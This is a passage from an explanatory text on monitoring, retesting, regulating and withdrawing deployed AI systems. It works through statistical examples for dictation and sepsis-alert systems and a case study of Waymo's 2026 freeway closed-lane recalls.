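Both figures assume independent results. If each doctor makes 20 dictations and results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05, the provider needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many dictations. It also cannot keep checking the results and stop at the first alarm, because five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give about a 14% chance of at least one. The provider can instead fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter limit for each.

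Detecting rare failures takes far more uses. By the rule of three, the provider needs about 300,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing a once-in-100,000 failure at least once. The first group's 14,000 dictations have only a 13% chance of including one. Once everybody has the new version, the failure will happen about once a day. If users notice and report one failure in ten, the provider needs about 3 million uses for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

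A staged rollout can catch failures that are fairly common and show up quickly, such as crashes, delays, a broken template or a clear rise in wrong drug names. It is a poor way to find rare failures, slow harm, or faults that appear only in conditions the first users never meet. An attacker may also wait for the full release. If one such failure could kill somebody, the provider has to look for it beforehand with stress tests, attack searches and simulations, because a rollout would reveal it only once it had happened.

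### Monitoring when the right answers arrive late

During a test, somebody knows what each recording says, but in daily use a hospital may learn of a wrong drug name only when a pharmacist queries it, and may miss others entirely. The hospital therefore has to monitor indirect signals, each of which can be misleading.

| Signal | How it gives a false alarm | How it misses a failure |
|---|---|---|
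| Input drift: recordings change | The hospital buys better microphones, and errors fall | A new drug sounds like an old one, and the recordings are otherwise the same |
| Output drift: transcripts change | Flu season brings more prescriptions for antivirals | The system confuses two drugs equally often in both directions, so the totals stay the same |
| Audited samples: a person checks some transcripts | A few errors fall into one week's sample by chance | The sample is too small to include the failure |
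| User reports | A news story prompts complaints about an unchanged system | A wrong dose looks plausible, and nobody questions it |

One measure of drift, which lenders use to check credit scores, is the population stability index. Suppose that 70% of recordings were quiet at release, 25% moderately noisy and 5% loud, and that the shares are now 50%, 35% and 15%. For each category, the tester multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old:

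−0.20 × ln(50/70) + 0.10 × ln(35/25) + 0.10 × ln(15/5) = 0.21

By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 are worth investigating and values above 0.25 indicate a large change. The index does not depend directly on the number of recordings, so it is more practical here than a significance test. With a million recordings, such a test would flag changes far too small to matter.

Of the four signals, only audited samples measure errors directly, but they are slow. Suppose the hospital checks 200 random transcripts a week and raises an alarm at four failures. At the normal failure rate of 0.5%, it expects one failure a week and about one false alarm a year. If the rate doubles to 1%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only 14%. If the hospital instead combines four weeks of results and raises the alarm at nine failures, that chance rises to about 41%, with a similar chance of a false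 alarm. The hospital can also check more of the noisy recordings, where it expects errors, and weight the results by how common such recordings are.

Delays in finding mistakes also distort the counts. If only half of all mistakes are found within a week, last week's count will look better than that of a week last month, even if the error rate hasn't changed. The hospital should allow the same time for finding mistakes in every week it compares, for instance by counting only those found within seven days of each dictation.

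Drift alarms are therefore best used to decide when and where to audit. A hospital that relies only on drift measures could miss the new drug for months.

### Retesting an update

Chen and Das compare maintaining an AI model to maintaining a car, with inspections, repairs and repeated tests, and point out that a repaired model can break again later. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because model weights do not wear out with use as brake pads do. A model gets worse because its surroundings change or because somebody changes the model.

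An update needs three sets of tests. The first repeats the original tests with the original thresholds to check whether the update has damaged anything that used to work. The second uses recent data from recipients, since the conditions in which they use the system may have changed. The third covers past failures. If the old version confused two drug names, the developers should record both names in many voices and rooms, because a model can learn to handle the one recording that caused the complaint and still confuse the names in other recordings.

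ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft standard on statistical tests, also requires providers to record each assessment of a system that keeps learning. These records can reveal a trend when the system is re-evaluated later. For example, a system that learns every night could lose a tenth of a point each week without failing any single comparison.

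Such systems can also learn to repeat their own mistakes. Suppose the dictation system treats every transcript that a doctor does not correct as a correct example. Tired doctors leave some errors in, so the system learns those errors and makes them more often. The provider can reduce the risk by training only on checked transcripts. It can also freeze a copy of the system each night, test it on old and new data, and put it into service only if it passes. These tests need old data, so the provider should get permission to keep a fixed test set before privacy rules require it to delete the recordings.

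### Change plans approved in advance

Fully reviewing every retrained model could take medical regulators longer than the retraining itself. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued an updated version in August 2025.

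A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for the data, retraining, testing and release of each change. The third assesses the risks and benefits. A plan for a sepsis alarm could work like this:

1. The manufacturer intends to retrain the model once a year on recent records, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis.
2. Before each release, it tests the model on sealed records. The share of cases caught may fall by at most 2 points, both overall and among patients over 69, and false alarms may not rise.
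3. The risk assessment covers the chance that the model will learn from doctors' reactions to earlier alerts, and the protocol includes a check for it.

If next year's model has a detection rate 4 percentage points lower among older patients, the manufacturer keeps the existing model in use. A version for children would need a new submission, because the plan does not cover new patient groups.

This arrangement's main strength is that it sets the thresholds before anyone has seen a result. But the FDA is approving a method for testing models that do not exist yet, so a plan from 2026 may leave out a condition that matters in 2029. The manufacturer could then follow the plan perfectly and still release a worse alarm.

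The FDA's guidance on monitoring is less settled. Its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI medical devices covers plans for monitoring performance after release. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure these devices' performance in real use and how to detect and respond to drift.

### Duties after release in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If the provider assesses its own system, the plan does not need outside approval.

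Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written monitoring plan. Article 26 requires recipients to monitor the system too, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Under Article 73, the provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody has died. If the system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

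These duties depend on information that the recipient usually has first. An employer that ranks staff with AI may receive complaints for months before the provider hears of any. The contract between them should therefore specify which failures the employer reports, how quickly and with what data.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how monitoring and updates can work in practice. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, the company began offering freeway rides in November 2025, extending the domain of use of a system that already carried passengers on city streets.

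Waymo's account of the first failures is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the autumn events. In the US, a "recall" can be a software update that doesn't require bringing the cars in.

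| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars and resumes freeway driving from 25 June. |
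| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes. On 6 November, Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to them. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| 10 November | A car tries to overtake police who are slowing the traffic, and briefly drives on the shoulder. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
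| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Despite its headline, Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the order covered only California and that Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway rides had been available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

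Waymo's safety committee met the day after the seven entries in May and restricted freeway driving. The June software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. But by October cars were entering closed lanes again, a danger to road workers whether or not the cause was the same.

A few days of data are too little to show whether the update of 6 November helped, hurt or did nothing. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of three or more in the next four days would be about 6%, assuming that incidents are independent. But the three cars entered on the same day, and Technopolis News reports that all three were in a single closure near Burlingame. If they count as one event, the chance of at least one event in four days would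 be 58% even if the update had changed nothing.

A successful fix would take much longer to confirm. Given the old incident rate, about 14 days without an incident would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that incidents had become less frequent. Showing that they had fallen to a tenth of that rate would take about 139 days without an incident, even if the cars met as many closures as before. Waymo could shorten the wait by building many closures on a test track or in simulation, with different cones, signs and lighting.

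The other November recall was about police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had been obeying an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Waymo had no remedy yet for the closed-lane problem, so its cars stayed off freeways.

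Installing an update is weak evidence that it fixed the fault. In December 2025, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. It also reported that every affected car already had the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

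### What the crash comparison can show

Waymo's published safety figures also look good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185.

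With 185 crashes, chance alone would shift the estimated reduction only within a range of roughly 79% to 85%. The human crash rate adds more uncertainty, because calculating it requires matching the roads Waymo drives on and estimating how many crashes people never report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that also favours Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

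These totals are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in ordinary use, but they are nearly useless for judging how safely the cars handle closed freeway lanes, because even a very dangerous fault there could barely change the totals. Suppose, with invented figures, that one mile in 10,000 runs past a closure and that Waymo's injury-crash rate there is 50 times the human average. In 271 million miles, the cars would drive 27,100 such miles and have about five injury crashes on them. Adding those five crashes to the 185 would change the reduction from 82.0% to 81.5%.

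The crash count also leaves out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents, so the count would include none of them. By the method used earlier for tests without failures, no collisions in 11 entries is compatible with a collision rate as high as 24% per entry. The share of closures that cars wrongly enter would be more useful, but calculating it requires a count of the closures they passed safely.

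Totals over several years also combine many versions of the software. An update can change the software's behaviour overnight, but it takes months to affect a total as large as 271 million miles. Most of those miles were probably not on freeways, because freeway rides for the public began only in November 2025.

California's order seems justified, because Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of repairs. Waymo's defenders could reasonably object that a ban sends some passengers back to human drivers, who crash more. That would be a good argument against taking the cars off every road, but the order is much narrower and leaves them on city streets, where the evidence for them is strongest.

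### How far a system can be withdrawn

Waymo could stop all its freeway rides because it owns every car. Other providers have less control over what they have released.

| Form | What the provider can do | What stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Restore an earlier model for everyone, often within a day | Letters and decisions based on earlier answers |
| App | Send an update, or make its server refuse old versions | Copies that work offline |
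| Vehicles the provider owns | Update them, park them or keep them off certain roads | Nothing, once every vehicle has obeyed |
| Vehicles it has sold | Send an update or ask owners to visit a workshop | Vehicles whose owners do neither |
| Released weights | Remove the download page and publish a warning | Every copy that somebody keeps |

How quickly a provider can withdraw an update depends partly on preparation. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update in about 24 hours because it still had the previous version. A provider should keep the last good release build, with its template, settings and software, and practise restoring it. The old version may be incompatible with stored data if the update changed the data's format. Restoring it may also bring back a security hole that the update had closed.

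A system can be withdrawn from only part of its domain of use, for example by keeping cars off freeways. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a similar recall in May, after Waymo's cars had driven into standing water, and the temporary remedy limited where and when the cars drove. A dictation provider could stop transcribing drug names in very noisy recordings and send those to a typist. This works only if the system can reliably recognize the excluded condition, and part of Waymo's problem was that its cars failed to recognize closed lanes.

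Stopping a system can also be dangerous. AESIA advises that a high-risk system should be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when nobody can adequately guarantee its robustness. A self-driving car that halts in a freeway lane would create a hazard, so it needs a safe place to stop and perhaps help from a remote operator. If a hospital's sepsis alarm is off, staff need to know that and have another way to check patients.

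Once a provider has released a model's weights, it can only persuade people to stop using a faulty version. It can publish the hash of the faulty file, describe the fault with examples that recipients can try, and offer a corrected version. It can also ask the companies that host the model to replace it, which would protect their customers at once. The clinic in Graz runs its own copy and is protected only if somebody there reads the warning, so the provider should offer a mailing list for safety notices from the day it publishes the weights.
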